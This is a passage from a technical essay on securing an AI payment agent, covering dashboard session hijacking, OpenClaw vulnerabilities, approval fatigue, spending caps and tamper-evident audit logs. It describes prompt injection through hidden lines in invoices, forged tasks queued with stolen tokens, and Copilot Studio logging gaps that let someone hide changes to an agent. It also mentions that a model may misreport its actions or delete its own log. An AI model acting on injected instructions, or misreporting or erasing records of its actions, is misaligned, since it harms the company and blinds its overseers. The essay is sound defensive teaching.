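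Claude Code can also forward its permission requests to a chat, so that the user can approve tool calls while away from the computer. But if the same chat account submits tasks and approves tool calls, a thief who takes it over can do both. Approval from that account still provides a check on the model, but to check the person submitting tasks as well, Ana's company would need Ben to approve from a different account.

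### What separation costs a small team

One objection is that a company with three employees can't involve several people in every payment. If Ben is on holiday and an invoice is due, he may give Ana his password. She then controls both accounts, and the log will show an independent approval that never happened, which is less safe than a rule that openly lets one person make payments.

Saltzer and Schroeder anticipated this problem with another of their principles, psychological acceptability, which requires protection to be easy enough that people routinely use it correctly. They also describe their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a small company can depart from one if it has considered the consequences.

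Separating programs takes much less work than separating people. Giving the agent its own account, keeping Ana's credentials away from it and having it treat invoices as data rather than instructions takes some initial work but adds no step to an ordinary payment. Even the smallest company should do this. Human approval takes time each time it is used, and Silverlock also advises reserving it for decisions that warrant it.

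Suppose the company makes 400 payments a month, of which 12 exceed 5,000 euros, and a careful review takes three minutes. Reviewing every payment would take Ben 20 hours a month, while reviewing only the large ones would take 36 minutes. He should review those 12 and any change to a supplier's bank account, because one false change could divert many later payments. T-1042 is small, names an approved supplier and matches an invoice, so it can go ahead on Ana's order alone.

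The company also needs a plan for Ben's absence. It could appoint a deputy, perhaps its outside accountant, with a separate account. If nobody suitable is available, it could hold large payments and bank-account changes for a day and notify Ana and Ben through a channel that neither the agent nor the dashboard controls. The delay would give them a chance to stop a fraudulent payment if one of them reads the message.

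## What a dashboard login proves

Ana's company doesn't require Ben's approval for payments of up to 5,000 euros, so it relies on Ana's order alone. She gives orders through the dashboard, which she logs in to each morning. Her login is good evidence of who was at the keyboard at 09:00, but much weaker evidence of who added a task five hours later.

### The request behind "add task"

When Ana logs in, the server checks her password and a code from her phone. It then creates a session token, a long random value, and sends it to her browser. The browser stores the token in a cookie, a small piece of data it sends back with every later request, so Ana doesn't have to log in again for each click.

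At 14:00 she types T-1042 and clicks "add task". The server receives the task text, the token, and technical details such as her network address. It looks up the token, finds the session Ana opened at 09:00, and writes "Ana" in the author field.

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current login rules of NIST, the US standards agency. Under its chapter *Session Management*, continuing a session depends on holding the session's token. The token must have at least 64 bits, so an attacker would normally steal one rather than guess it. The rules are stricter for access tokens, which let an application act for a user. A service must not treat an access token as a sign that the user is present unless it has other evidence, because the token may still work long after the user has left.

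The server could receive the same request in several other ways:

- A thief copies the token from Ana's browser and sends the request from another computer.
- A colleague uses her unlocked laptop while she is at lunch.
- A malicious browser extension changes the supplier after she clicks the button.
- A page on another website makes her browser send the request, and the browser attaches the cookie automatically.

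The last of these is cross-site request forgery. The usual defence is to put a secret value in the dashboard's form, where other websites can't read it, and NIST requires a check of this kind. The other three need different defences. A valid token shows that someone, or some program, could use Ana's session, but not that she was present, saw this text, or intended the payment.

### A perfect signature on T-1043

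Suppose this time the next task, T-1043, comes from a thief. Malware on Ana's laptop copies her session token at 14:20, and at 14:30 the thief uses it to queue "pay invoice 93 to supplier B, 4,900 euros, before 18:00". Supplier B is on the company's approved list, but its owner is the thief's accomplice. The dashboard's server keeps a signing key for each operator and signs records for whoever is logged in.

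| Check | What the software compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The record with Ana's public key | Valid |
| Author | "Ana" with the owner of the key | Match |
| Freshness | The times and the one-time number | Current and unused |
| Ana's rights | 4,900 euros with her limit of 5,000 | Within the limit |
| Capability token | The proposed payment with the terms of T-1043 | Match |

The agent pays supplier B. Every check worked correctly, but the server had attributed the thief's order to Ana before signing the record. NIST's *B.6 Session Management*, from an older edition of the guidelines, describes the ability to hijack a session as just as damaging as an authentication failure.

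The company could make the record more accurate by replacing "ordered by Ana" with "requested in a session that Ana opened at 09:00 with a password and a code". The admission check could then refuse large payments from sessions more than, say, 15 minutes old. This check helps only against an intruder who has a token but doesn't control the server, because someone who controls the server could fake a recent login.

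### Flaws in OpenClaw's operator login

OpenClaw has a browser dashboard for operators and a gateway service that controls the agent's settings and passes messages to it. In early 2026, OpenClaw's maintainers published advisories about three flaws that could give an attacker operator access.

The first, CVE-2026-25253, let an attacker steal the operator's token if the operator clicked a crafted link. According to OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), which reprints the maintainers' advisory, the dashboard accepted the gateway's address from the link without checking it. As soon as the page loaded, the dashboard connected to that address, which could be the attacker's server, and sent it the stored token. The attacker could then use the token to change the agent's tool permissions and run commands on the operator's machine.

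Restricting a gateway to connections from its own machine didn't stop this attack, because the operator's own browser made the connection. The maintainers fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29 by asking users to confirm a new gateway address. On 4 February, the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026) reported no confirmed widespread exploitation, but advised users who had visited untrusted sites with an affected version to replace their tokens. That advice makes sense because an update doesn't necessarily cancel a token that someone has already copied.

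In the second flaw, CVE-2026-28472, the gateway checked whether a token was present but not whether it was valid. The gateway normally requires a new device to prove its identity, but OSV's *GHSA-rv39-79c4-7459* (2026) explains that the gateway could skip this step if the connection request contained any token. The attack also required that the attacker could reach the gateway and that the gateway accepted connections through Tailscale, a private networking service, without validating the shared token or password. The flaw has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, but the maintainers say there is typically nobody to exploit it if only trusted users can reach the gateway, so the score is a poor guide to the risk for any one installation.

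The third, CVE-2026-32025, let a malicious web page guess the gateway's password through the operator's browser. According to OSV's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026), OpenClaw's limit on failed attempts did not apply to connections from the same machine. The attack worked only if the operator opened the page and the gateway used a password weak enough to guess. NIST normally allows at most 100 consecutive failures before the service disables that login method, a limit that would protect all but the weakest passwords. The maintainers now limit attempts that come through a browser.

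Another advisory, GitLab's *GHSA-rchv-x836-w7xp* (2026), describes how OpenClaw's Mac application put the gateway's token and password in the dashboard's web address. The dashboard then saved the token in browser storage that scripts could read. NIST advises against this kind of storage because a malicious script on the page could copy the secret.

An attacker with a single stolen operator login could both change OpenClaw's settings and give it tasks.

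### Twitter's internal tools in 2020

In July 2020, hackers used Twitter's staff tools to take over the accounts of Barack Obama, Jeff Bezos, Elon Musk and others. New York State's Department of Financial Services investigated the attack, in which several cryptocurrency companies it regulates also lost control of their accounts.

According to Cooley's (2020) summary of the regulator's findings, *Superintendent Linda Lacewell Announces Release*, the hackers phoned Twitter employees and pretended to work in its IT department. Four employees gave up their login details through a fake website, and the hackers entered them on the real one. This triggered requests for a second form of identification, and some of the employees responded. TechTarget's *Twitter hackers posed as IT staff, used VPN issues as a lure* adds that the hackers reached Twitter's internal administrative tools.

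The attackers then posted offers to "double your bitcoin" from the stolen accounts and took more than $118,000 from people who believed them. The posts came from the real accounts, so readers couldn't tell from the account name that someone else had written them. An agent that acts on instructions from a dashboard likewise can't tell from the account name whether someone else wrote them.

The regulator found that Twitter lacked adequate access controls and security monitoring, and had no chief information security officer. Cooley also concludes that companies must train employees to recognise such attempts. Training may help, but the hackers needed to fool only a few people, so a company shouldn't depend on every employee noticing a fake website.

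### Logins that a fake website can't pass on

NIST defines phishing resistance as protection that doesn't depend on the user's vigilance. A code that Ana reads from her phone and types into a page doesn't qualify, because a fake site can pass it to the real one immediately.

A login based on WebAuthn, a web standard, does qualify. Ana's security key or phone holds a secret that works only with the dashboard's domain name. If she opens a fake dashboard at a different address, her device won't produce a response the real dashboard would accept, even if she believes the page is genuine. WebAuthn would probably have defeated the fake website in the Twitter attack. The hackers might still have persuaded the help desk to register a new key for them, so the company needs to protect its recovery procedure equally well.

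A stronger login doesn't protect the session that follows, because malware that copies Ana's cookie at 14:20 doesn't need her security key. NIST mentions an emerging remedy, device-bound sessions, in which the browser proves that it has a key stored on Ana's device. A copied cookie would then be useless on another computer, but malware could still queue T-1043 from Ana's own laptop while her session was open.

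Shorter sessions give the thief less time, but NIST warns that making people log in constantly encourages workarounds, such as storing the secret that unlocks their login device. No login method stops Ana from ordering a dishonest payment herself.

### Logging in again for a risky task

The dashboard could let Ana queue routine payments with her morning session but require her to touch her security key before she pays a new account or queues a payment of more than, say, 2,000 euros. T-1043 would then fail if the thief had only her session token.

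NIST calls the aim of such a step "authentication intent". If the user has to respond to each request, for example by pressing a button on the key, it's harder for malware to use the key without the user's knowledge. A key that responds automatically whenever Ana's laptop is unlocked gives much less protection.

Single sign-on can make this check weaker than it looks. Ana might log in once to a company-wide identity service, which then confirms her identity to the dashboard. NIST notes that when the dashboard's session expires, the identity service may issue a new confirmation without asking her to log in again. The dashboard therefore has to check when she last authenticated, and refuse if that was too long ago.

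Even a real touch of the key doesn't show what Ana meant to order. Malware could wait until she pays supplier A, let her touch the key, and send supplier B's details to the server instead. If one touch unlocks risky tasks for the next ten minutes, the malware can add T-1043 during that time without replacing her order.

### Signing the task that Ana can see

The company can close this gap by having Ana sign each task on a device with its own screen, such as her phone. She drafts T-1042 on her laptop, and the phone displays the supplier, account number, amount, invoice and deadline. When she approves, the phone signs exactly that record. The thief can still submit a draft of T-1043 through Ana's stolen session, but the admission check will reject it without a signature from the phone.

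The phone must build its display from the same data that it signs. If the laptop sends a readable description and a separate record, malware can describe supplier A while submitting a payment to supplier B. An ordinary security key can sign a value that represents the task, but it has no screen, so Ana has to trust the laptop to show her the right text.

Malware that controls the phone can display one payment and sign another. An administrator could also register an extra phone in Ana's name, so a second administrator should confirm new devices. Finally, Ana may approve a false record even when it is in front of her.

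*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how a prompt's content affects such decisions. Eighty volunteers reviewed actions proposed by an agent. Half the actions broke the user's instructions, sometimes in ways that were visible only from earlier steps. For example, an agent might ask to send a file to an approved auditor when the user had allowed only summary totals and the file contained full invoices. Each volunteer saw one type of prompt and made 12 decisions.

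| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

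More information seems to have helped, though people took longer and rejected slightly more legitimate actions. The benefit of rearranging the facts is less certain, because the statistical interval for the difference between the last two prompts includes zero. Hossain and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory and didn't register it in advance.

Ana's phone should therefore show more than "Approve task T-1043?". It could show the account number and "first payment to this account". Ana may not remember supplier B's account number, but she might wonder why she was paying this account for the first time.

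### Asking through a second channel

An easier option is to ask Ana to confirm each task after someone queues it in her name. If she has to answer "yes" in a phone app before the agent pays 4,900 euros to supplier B, a thief with only her dashboard session can't approve the payment.

The channel has to be separate in practice. An email doesn't help if Ana's mailbox is open in the browser that the malware controls. A message in the dashboard doesn't help either, for the same reason that the agents in *Agents of Chaos* couldn't detect a hijacked Discord account by asking the account itself. NIST restricts phone calls and text messages for login codes and requires organisations that use them to offer an alternative.

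The message should describe the payment, because Ana can't tell what a code with no explanation is for. If she has to type the code into the dashboard, a fake dashboard can collect it and use it to confirm T-1043. Answering in the app avoids this.

The server records Ana's answer, so someone who controls the server can record a "yes" that she never gave. If her phone signed the answer instead, a separate admission check could detect this. For a small company, a second channel is still a large improvement over a session token alone, because stealing a token is usually easier than also taking over the server.

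### How often people approve dangerous requests

Both kinds of confirmation depend on Ana reading what she approves. Most of the evidence on whether people do this comes from programmers supervising coding agents, and it isn't encouraging.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts from its coding agent. The high approval rate alone proves little, because most requests are probably harmless. Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one prompt partway through each session displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

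Anthropic published these results to support a feature that replaces most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people perform badly. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where a mistake would have no consequences for them. But the result is still striking because the command was meant to be obviously dangerous. Hossain's volunteers did much better, perhaps because half of the actions they saw were unsafe and reviewing them was their only job. A busy operator who sees one forged task among hundreds of real ones is more like Anthropic's testers.

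In other studies, people also often approved actions that went too far. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports that participants approved 40.3%, 46.1% and 66.8% of the overreaching actions they saw in prompts under three conditions. The highest rate came from people who had written their own permission rules. They were asked only about actions that those rules referred to them, so the comparison doesn't show that writing rules made them less careful.

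*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people reviewing code written by AI agents approved more of it over time and wrote 28% fewer comments. The paper favours habit as the explanation but can't rule out a reasonable increase in trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reviewed 290 reports, 80 of which involved users who had let their agents act without asking. These users accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

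Ana has an advantage over these reviewers because she would be confirming orders she had just written, while they judged actions an agent had chosen. If her phone asks about a payment to supplier B when she hasn't ordered anything, she has a good reason to refuse. A patient thief could reduce this advantage by submitting T-1043 seconds after she submits T-1042, when she expects a prompt. Asking her only about unusual payments would make each request more noticeable.

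Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, and its performance didn't decline over long sessions. The company could use software to flag strange payments in a similar way, though a forged order that looked routine would probably still get through.

### Delays and spending caps

Delays and caps can limit the loss even if every earlier control fails. They also limit what Ana herself could steal, which identity checks cannot do.

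Suppose that each working day the company makes 20 payments of about 1,200 euros, or about 24,000 euros in total, so it sets a daily cap of 30,000. If a thief has access for n calendar days before anyone notices, the loss is at most n × 30,000 euros. A theft that began on Friday and was noticed on Monday could cost up to 120,000 euros, because it would cover four daily caps. The cap is useful but far from sufficient. A much lower cap on payments to new accounts, perhaps 5,000 euros a week, would reduce the loss without affecting most routine payments.

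The one-day hold suggested for Ben's absences could also apply to every first payment to an account, whether or not he is away. T-1043 would then wait until the next afternoon, while T-1042 would still meet its 18:00 deadline.

Both controls must be out of reach of Ana's dashboard session. In the Twitter attack, the cryptocurrency companies Coinbase, Square, Gemini and Bitstamp quickly blocked transfers to the hackers' addresses. They could do this because they controlled some of the payments and didn't depend on Twitter's logins.

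### Which controls would have stopped the AIXBT theft

According to The Block, AIXBT's maintainer called the theft a "dashboard access hack" that didn't compromise other "core systems". If this is correct, controls outside the dashboard might have remained intact. But the maintainer has said so little that any judgement about a particular control depends on undisclosed facts, which the last column lists.

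| Control | Would it have stopped the theft? | Undisclosed facts |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant login | Yes, if the intruder logged in with a phished or guessed password; no, if the intruder hijacked a session or exploited a software flaw | How the intruder got in, and what login AIXBT used |
| Device-bound session | Yes, if the intruder used a copied session token on another computer | Whether the intruder stole a token |
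| Fresh login before a tip | Probably, if the intruder had only a session token | Which credentials the intruder had, and whether the dashboard could recognise a queued reply as a tip |
| Signature on an operator's own device | Probably, if the software that published replies rejected unsigned ones | Whether the intruder was an insider, and whether the intruder could change the trusted keys or bypass the queue |
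| Confirmation through a second channel | Probably, if silence counted as a refusal | Whether the intruder controlled that channel, and whether an operator would have approved by mistake |
| Delay | Only if somebody had noticed and cancelled the transfer in time | Who was watching at 02:00 UTC, and whether the dashboard could switch off the delay |
| Spending cap at the wallet | It would have reduced the loss, but not prevented it | Whether Simulacrum supported a cap, and whether the intruder could have raised it or repeated the transfer |

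Of these controls, the cap's effectiveness depends least on how the intruder got in. A limit of 0.5 ETH a day, enforced at the wallet, would have cut the first day's loss by about 99%, as long as the intruder couldn't change it. It might also have been the least inconvenient control, unless AIXBT regularly sent large tips.

Signatures made on an operator's device protect against more kinds of intrusion than a stronger login. They could work against a stolen password, a hijacked session and some flaws in the dashboard, but not against an insider with a registered device. The publishing software would also have had to check the signature on each reply, in case the replies bypassed the model.

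### When a login is enough

Some agents don't need any of these extra controls. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* says each gateway is meant for one operator or a team whose members trust each other. It calls demanding a signature on every message a "common misread" of the login's purpose. People who don't trust each other should use separate gateways.

This is a reasonable position for an agent that one person runs on one computer. Malware that controls that computer can probably steal the signing key or change the agent's files, so signatures made there would add little protection. OpenClaw's maintainers also assume that someone may manipulate the model, and they try to limit the harm by restricting who can talk to the agent and what it can do.

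An example with invented numbers shows when confirmation is worth the effort. Suppose Ana spends ten seconds confirming each of 400 tasks a month. That is about 13 hours a year, or 400 euros at 30 euros an hour. Suppose also that there is a 2% chance each year that someone steals her session. If the worst a thief could do is make the agent write 500 euros' worth of useless reports, the expected loss is 10 euros a year, far less than the cost of confirmation. For a payment agent that could lose 120,000 euros, the expected loss is 2,400 euros a year, and confirmation would be worthwhile if it prevented at least one theft in six.

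The company has to base this calculation on the worst thing the agent's permissions allow, including changes to the agent's own settings, rather than on the agent's usual work. An agent that summarises meetings is still high-stakes if its login also lets an intruder run commands on a server full of customer data. AIXBT usually posted market commentary, but it also had a wallet holding at least 55.5 ETH.

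## Audit logs

AIXBT's maintainer published a few posts about the theft but no log, so outsiders can't tell which account queued the two replies or what the software did with them. An audit log is a running record of events that investigators can consult. It doesn't prevent theft, but without one a company may be unable to establish who ordered a disputed payment and under what authority.

### Eight entries for one payment

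Suppose that this time nobody withdraws Ana's rights, and the agent pays supplier A at 16:00. The log should contain these entries:

| No. | Time | Written by | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 | Dashboard | Ana's account opens session 31 with a password and a phone code |
| 2 | 14:00 | Queue | Session 31 adds T-1042; full text, signature and hash of the record; no approval required |
| 3 | 14:50 | Queue | A worker takes T-1042, which nobody has changed or replaced |
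| 4 | 14:50 | Admission check | Accepts the record with this hash; result of each test; number of the capability token |
| 5 | 15:58 | Harness | Gives the model T-1042, invoice 88 and the warehouse's delivery confirmation; hash of each |
| 6 | 16:00 | Harness | The model proposes 1,200 euros to supplier A's account for invoice 88 |
| 7 | 16:00 | Monitor | Permits the call under that token and version 7 of Ana's rights |
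| 8 | 16:01 | Monitor | The bank accepts the payment and returns a confirmation number |

The session number links entry 1 to entry 2, and the task number links the rest. Entry 2 records that the payment needed no approval, because a blank field could also mean that somebody had failed to log one. Cancellations, replacements, refusals and changes to Ana's limit need their own entries.

The company can partly replace some missing entries. Its bank statement would confirm the payment in entry 8, and it could repeat the monitor's comparison in entry 7 if it had kept version 7 of Ana's rights. Entry 2 is much harder to replace. If it were missing and the queue had deleted the finished task, the log would show that the agent paid under a token for T-1042, but not what T-1042 ordered or which session added it. The company could check a copy of the task's text against the hash in entry 4, but it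 couldn't recover the text from the hash.

The entries also help locate a fault. Suppose the model had proposed paying supplier B. If entry 2 also named supplier B, investigators should look for a forged or mistaken order. If entry 2 named supplier A, the change happened after Ana's order, and entry 5 would identify the documents to examine.

Entry 5 shows what the model read, which may differ from what made it act. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, also distinguishes what influenced an action from what justified it. For example, a hidden line in invoice 88 could cause a payment to supplier B without showing that supplier B is owed any money.

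The model shouldn't write any of these entries. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, have the harness write them because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. Their proposed format resembles the table but also counts how often the agent has used each approval, which would expose an approval used twice. They cite a study that tried to check old agent logs against security policies and found that the logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps.

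To show Ana's authority to order the payment, the log also has to identify who set her limit. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) records the policy's owner and the final authority alongside the person who made the request, and whether the agent used a company or personal account. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) adds who may challenge an action and who reviews the challenge. This matters to supplier A, which can't read the log but may need the company to look something up in it.

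### Chaining the entries

Suppose a dishonest administrator edits entry 2 so that it names Ben's session instead of Ana's. In an ordinary database, this might leave no trace. A hash chain makes such edits detectable by computing a value for each entry from the entry itself and the previous value:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) ‖ entry i)

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. Changing entry 2 changes h(2), which changes h(3), and so on up to h(8), so the stored values no longer match the entries.

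The formula contains no secret, however, so the administrator can recompute h(2) to h(8) and store the new values. Deleting entries from the end is even easier. If the administrator deletes entries 7 and 8, the other six still form a valid chain.

Both tricks fail if somebody outside the administrator's control has a copy of h(8). The company could send the latest value to its outside accountant every hour. The administrator could still rewrite or remove anything added since the last copy, so more frequent copies give better protection.

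Schneier and Kelsey describe a way to protect log entries on a machine that an attacker may later take over. The logging software uses a secret key to compute a tag for each entry, derives the next key from the current one with a hash function, and erases the old key. An intruder who takes over the machine at 15:00 finds only the current key and can't forge tags for earlier entries. A trusted party with the starting key can later check all the tags. The intruder can still invent entries after 15:00, because the machine has to hold a working key to keep logging.

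### Proving one entry among a million

Suppose the company's log has a million entries and Ana disputes one of them. To prove with a hash chain that the entry belongs to the log, the company also has to supply every later entry, half a million on average. Even if it built the chain from 32-byte hashes of the entries, the proof would be about 16 megabytes.

A Merkle tree, which can also summarise a long queue, needs far less, because a single value (the root) covers every entry. If the log contained only the eight entries above, the company could prove that entry 2 belongs to it by supplying the entry and three hashes. The accountant would compute:

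```
a    = H(entry 2)
b    = H(hash of entry 1, a)
c    = H(b, hash covering entries 3 and 4)
root = H(c, hash covering entries 5 to 8)
```

If the result matches the root the accountant already has, entry 2 is in the log unchanged. This is an inclusion proof. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of a million entries needs a proof of about log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

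In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) compared a hash chain with their tree for a log of 80 million events. The hash chain might need 800 megabytes to prove that a randomly chosen event was in the log, while the tree needed about 3 kilobytes. Their prototype added 1,750 events per second on one processor core, far more than a payment agent would need.

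The tree can also prove that nobody has changed earlier entries. Suppose the accountant saved the root at 15:00, when the log had four entries, and that it has eight by 18:00. The company supplies one hash covering entries 5 to 8, and the accountant hashes it together with the saved root. If the result matches the new root, the first four entries are still the same.

Crosby and Wallach extended the tree so that the server can prove a search result is complete. Each branch stores the amount of the largest payment beneath it, and the hashes cover that amount. When the accountant asks for every payment above 5,000 euros, the server can leave out whole branches and prove that they contain no payment above that amount, a shortcut that a hash chain does not offer.

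Certificate Transparency uses a similar tree on a much larger scale. It publicly logs the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity. *RFC 9162*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies its second version and credits Crosby and Wallach. Before hashing, the log puts one byte in front of each entry and a different byte in front of each pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair as an entry.

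### Checking the log

Crosby and Wallach write that "tamper-evidence requires auditing". If whoever runs the server knows that nobody will check a particular root, they can change the entries behind it. The design therefore assumes that the server may be untrustworthy but at least one auditor is honest, and that whoever adds an entry passes the signed root to the auditors.

A dishonest server could also keep two logs, showing the accountant one with T-1043 and Ben one without it. Both logs would pass every test, so Ben and the accountant could detect this only by comparing the roots they received. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their specification doesn't solve this problem, so users still have to trust each log to some extent.

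Checking hashes also doesn't reveal whether an entry records a theft. Like the login behind it, an entry identifies Ana's account but not who used it. Even an unaltered entry doesn't show whether she ordered the payment, was deceived into ordering it, or is lying.

Certificate Transparency lets domain owners watch the logs for certificates they never requested. Ana's company could similarly send her a daily list of the tasks logged under her name, through a channel the dashboard doesn't control. She is the person most likely to notice that she never ordered a payment to supplier B. The list would probably arrive after the money had gone, but it could prevent a second theft. It wouldn't help if Ana were the thief, so the accountant should also look at new payees.

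### Who can write to the log, and who can read it

If the payment agent can edit its own log, a hidden instruction in invoice 88 can cause it to delete the evidence. The dashboard's administrator could also delete evidence after a fraud. The company should run the log as a separate service that accepts new entries but has no function for changing or deleting them. The queue, the harness and the monitor each need their own credentials to add entries, so a compromised worker can't write entries in the monitor's name. Administrators can read the log, as in the permission table, but they shouldn't control the only copy.

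Shah and Kathrotia assume that nobody has compromised the harness and that no operator can rewrite the store. That is a large assumption for a company with three employees, where the person who runs the dashboard probably runs the log server too. An outside copy of the latest root makes a later rewrite detectable, but it doesn't expose false entries from a compromised harness, because the log preserves false entries in the same way as true ones. Shah and Kathrotia also leave two attacks unsolved, in which an attacker floods the log with events or finds a route that the harness doesn't record.

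*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) proves that, in its own software, each decision to approve, reject or escalate an action adds exactly one entry to the log, no other step adds any, and existing entries never change. This rules out some programming errors. However, the proof covers only the program's steps, so it doesn't rule out someone editing the log file on disk.

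Audit logs can also expose confidential information. T-1042's log contains a supplier's name, a bank account and a price, and other agents may handle medical notes or passwords. A company can reduce the exposure by logging hashes instead of text. According to Bernstein's *Signed A2A message receipts*, Bernstein, a tool for running groups of agents, logs a hash of each message between agents but never the message itself.

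A plain hash does not hide predictable text well. Someone who knows the format of Ana's orders can hash "pay invoice 88 to supplier A" with every plausible amount until a hash matches. T-1042's random one-time number would prevent this only while it stays secret, and the company may have sent it to the bank as a payment reference. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes for identifiers, with the full text in an encrypted store that few people can open. That would suit entry 2, since investigators need the text. The company could later delete the text but keep the hash, and the chain or tree would still verify.

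Keeping text also has legal consequences. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) points out that opponents in a lawsuit could demand every file an AI assistant opened on a user's behalf, even briefly, because the log shows they might be relevant.

### Entries that Copilot never wrote

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can find and summarise a company's files. The audit log should list each file it opens for a user, but on 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio noticed that the log sometimes didn't. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, when a user asked Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it, Copilot produced the summary but the log contained no reference to the file.

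An employee who planned to leave for a competitor could have used this to read documents unnoticed. It could also happen by accident. Korman found it while trying to generate ordinary log entries for a product test.

Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and told Korman that the full fix would arrive on 17 August. It gave the flaw no number in the public vulnerability catalogue and told him it had no plans to notify customers. heise online's *AI assistant* also reported that Microsoft had informed neither customers nor the public. Pistachio adds that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had reported the same problem a year earlier. Most of this account comes from Korman, but Office 365 for IT Pros repeated the test after Microsoft's fix. It asked for a summary with no link or reference, and the file details appeared in the log.

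A hash chain wouldn't have revealed this gap, because nobody had altered an entry and every value would have matched. The incomplete entries also remain incomplete after the fix, so a company investigating who opened its files before then may find no record of Copilot being used and wrongly conclude that nobody used it to open them.

Copilot Studio, a related Microsoft product that lets companies build their own agents, did not log some configuration changes. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes tests in August 2025 in which four kinds of change left no log entry, although Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged. Someone with permission to edit an agent could have removed its login requirement, turned off conversation logging and published the new version. They could then have extracted data from the agent as an anonymous user,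 leaving no record of the changes or the conversation.

Microsoft fixed the logging by October 2025, and Datadog confirmed that all four events appeared. In November, two of them were missing again. Datadog still saw those two only intermittently in 2026, while Microsoft's engineers said in March that they couldn't reproduce the problem. Intermittent logging is especially awkward because one successful test seems to show that logging works.

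Datadog found the gaps by making each change, waiting 24 hours and searching for the entry. Ana's company could do the same with a small test payment every month and after each software update. It should also compare the log with its bank statement. A payment on the statement without a matching entry 8 indicates a gap in the log, even if the hashes match.

### Linking records across agents

A single log works well when one company controls every step. If one company runs the planning agent and another runs the payment agent, each has its own log, and the payment may depend on events in both. *Agent Transaction Protocol (ATP)* (Bates, 2026) proposes a common format in which each action is a signed record that refers to the records that led to it.

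For T-1042, the payment record could have two parents, Ana's order and the warehouse's delivery confirmation. Each record's identifier is a hash of its contents, including its parents' identifiers. Changing Ana's order would change its identifier, so the reference in the payment record would no longer match. An investigator can follow the references back from the payment.

Each entry includes the time, the agent, the type of action, and hashes of its input and output. An optional "actor" field names the person or service that authorized the agent to act. If the field is missing, software must conclude that the agent acted on nobody's behalf. Bates acknowledges that software can't tell this apart from a case where the developer failed to fill in the field. A payment agent should therefore use a stricter version of the format that requires the actor field. Even then, the agent's signature wouldn't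 prove that Ana gave the order. Proving that would take something like a signed delegation receipt.

Records with identical contents get the same identifier, so ATP treats them as one record. If the agent paid supplier A twice and both records had the same time and contents, the log could show only one payment. Bates advises developers to add a precise timestamp or a random number to each record.

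As with a hash chain, whoever stores the newest record can drop it unnoticed. Companies also have to agree separately on how to find each other's public keys and retrieve each other's records. ATP is an early individual proposal, and its first version expires on 11 November 2026.

Wang and colleagues found little reporting of tamper-evident records in the research systems they surveyed. They found these works by following citations from 15 starting works, so they may have missed some systems. Shah and Kathrotia built hash-chained records and tested them in 240 runs with deliberately introduced faults. They report that the records exposed violations that ordinary tool-call logs missed. They designed both the records and the test, so the result still needs checking on somebody else's agent.

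### The EU's logging duties

The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk AI systems. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 12*, these systems must be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The EU postponed this duty in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI:

| Type of high-risk system | Logging duty applies from |
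|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed areas, such as employment, education and credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery | 2 August 2028 |

The original date for stand-alone systems was 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. An agent that only pays suppliers' invoices probably falls outside both groups. If Ana's company used the same agent to assess job applicants, the agent would probably fall into the first group.

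Providers, the companies that supply such systems, must keep the logs they control for as long as suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law sets a different rule. *Record-Keeping*, a draft compliance guide from the company BAUER GROUP, lists the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. Data-protection law can also affect how long they may keep personal information.

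These duties leave most of the design open. The appliedAI Institute notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record, and Article 12 doesn't prescribe hash chains or outside copies. A provider might therefore satisfy the article with a log that an administrator could rewrite without detection. Six months may also be too short for a payment agent. If an auditor questions T-1042 at the end of the financial year, the company will need log entries that may be up to twelve months old.
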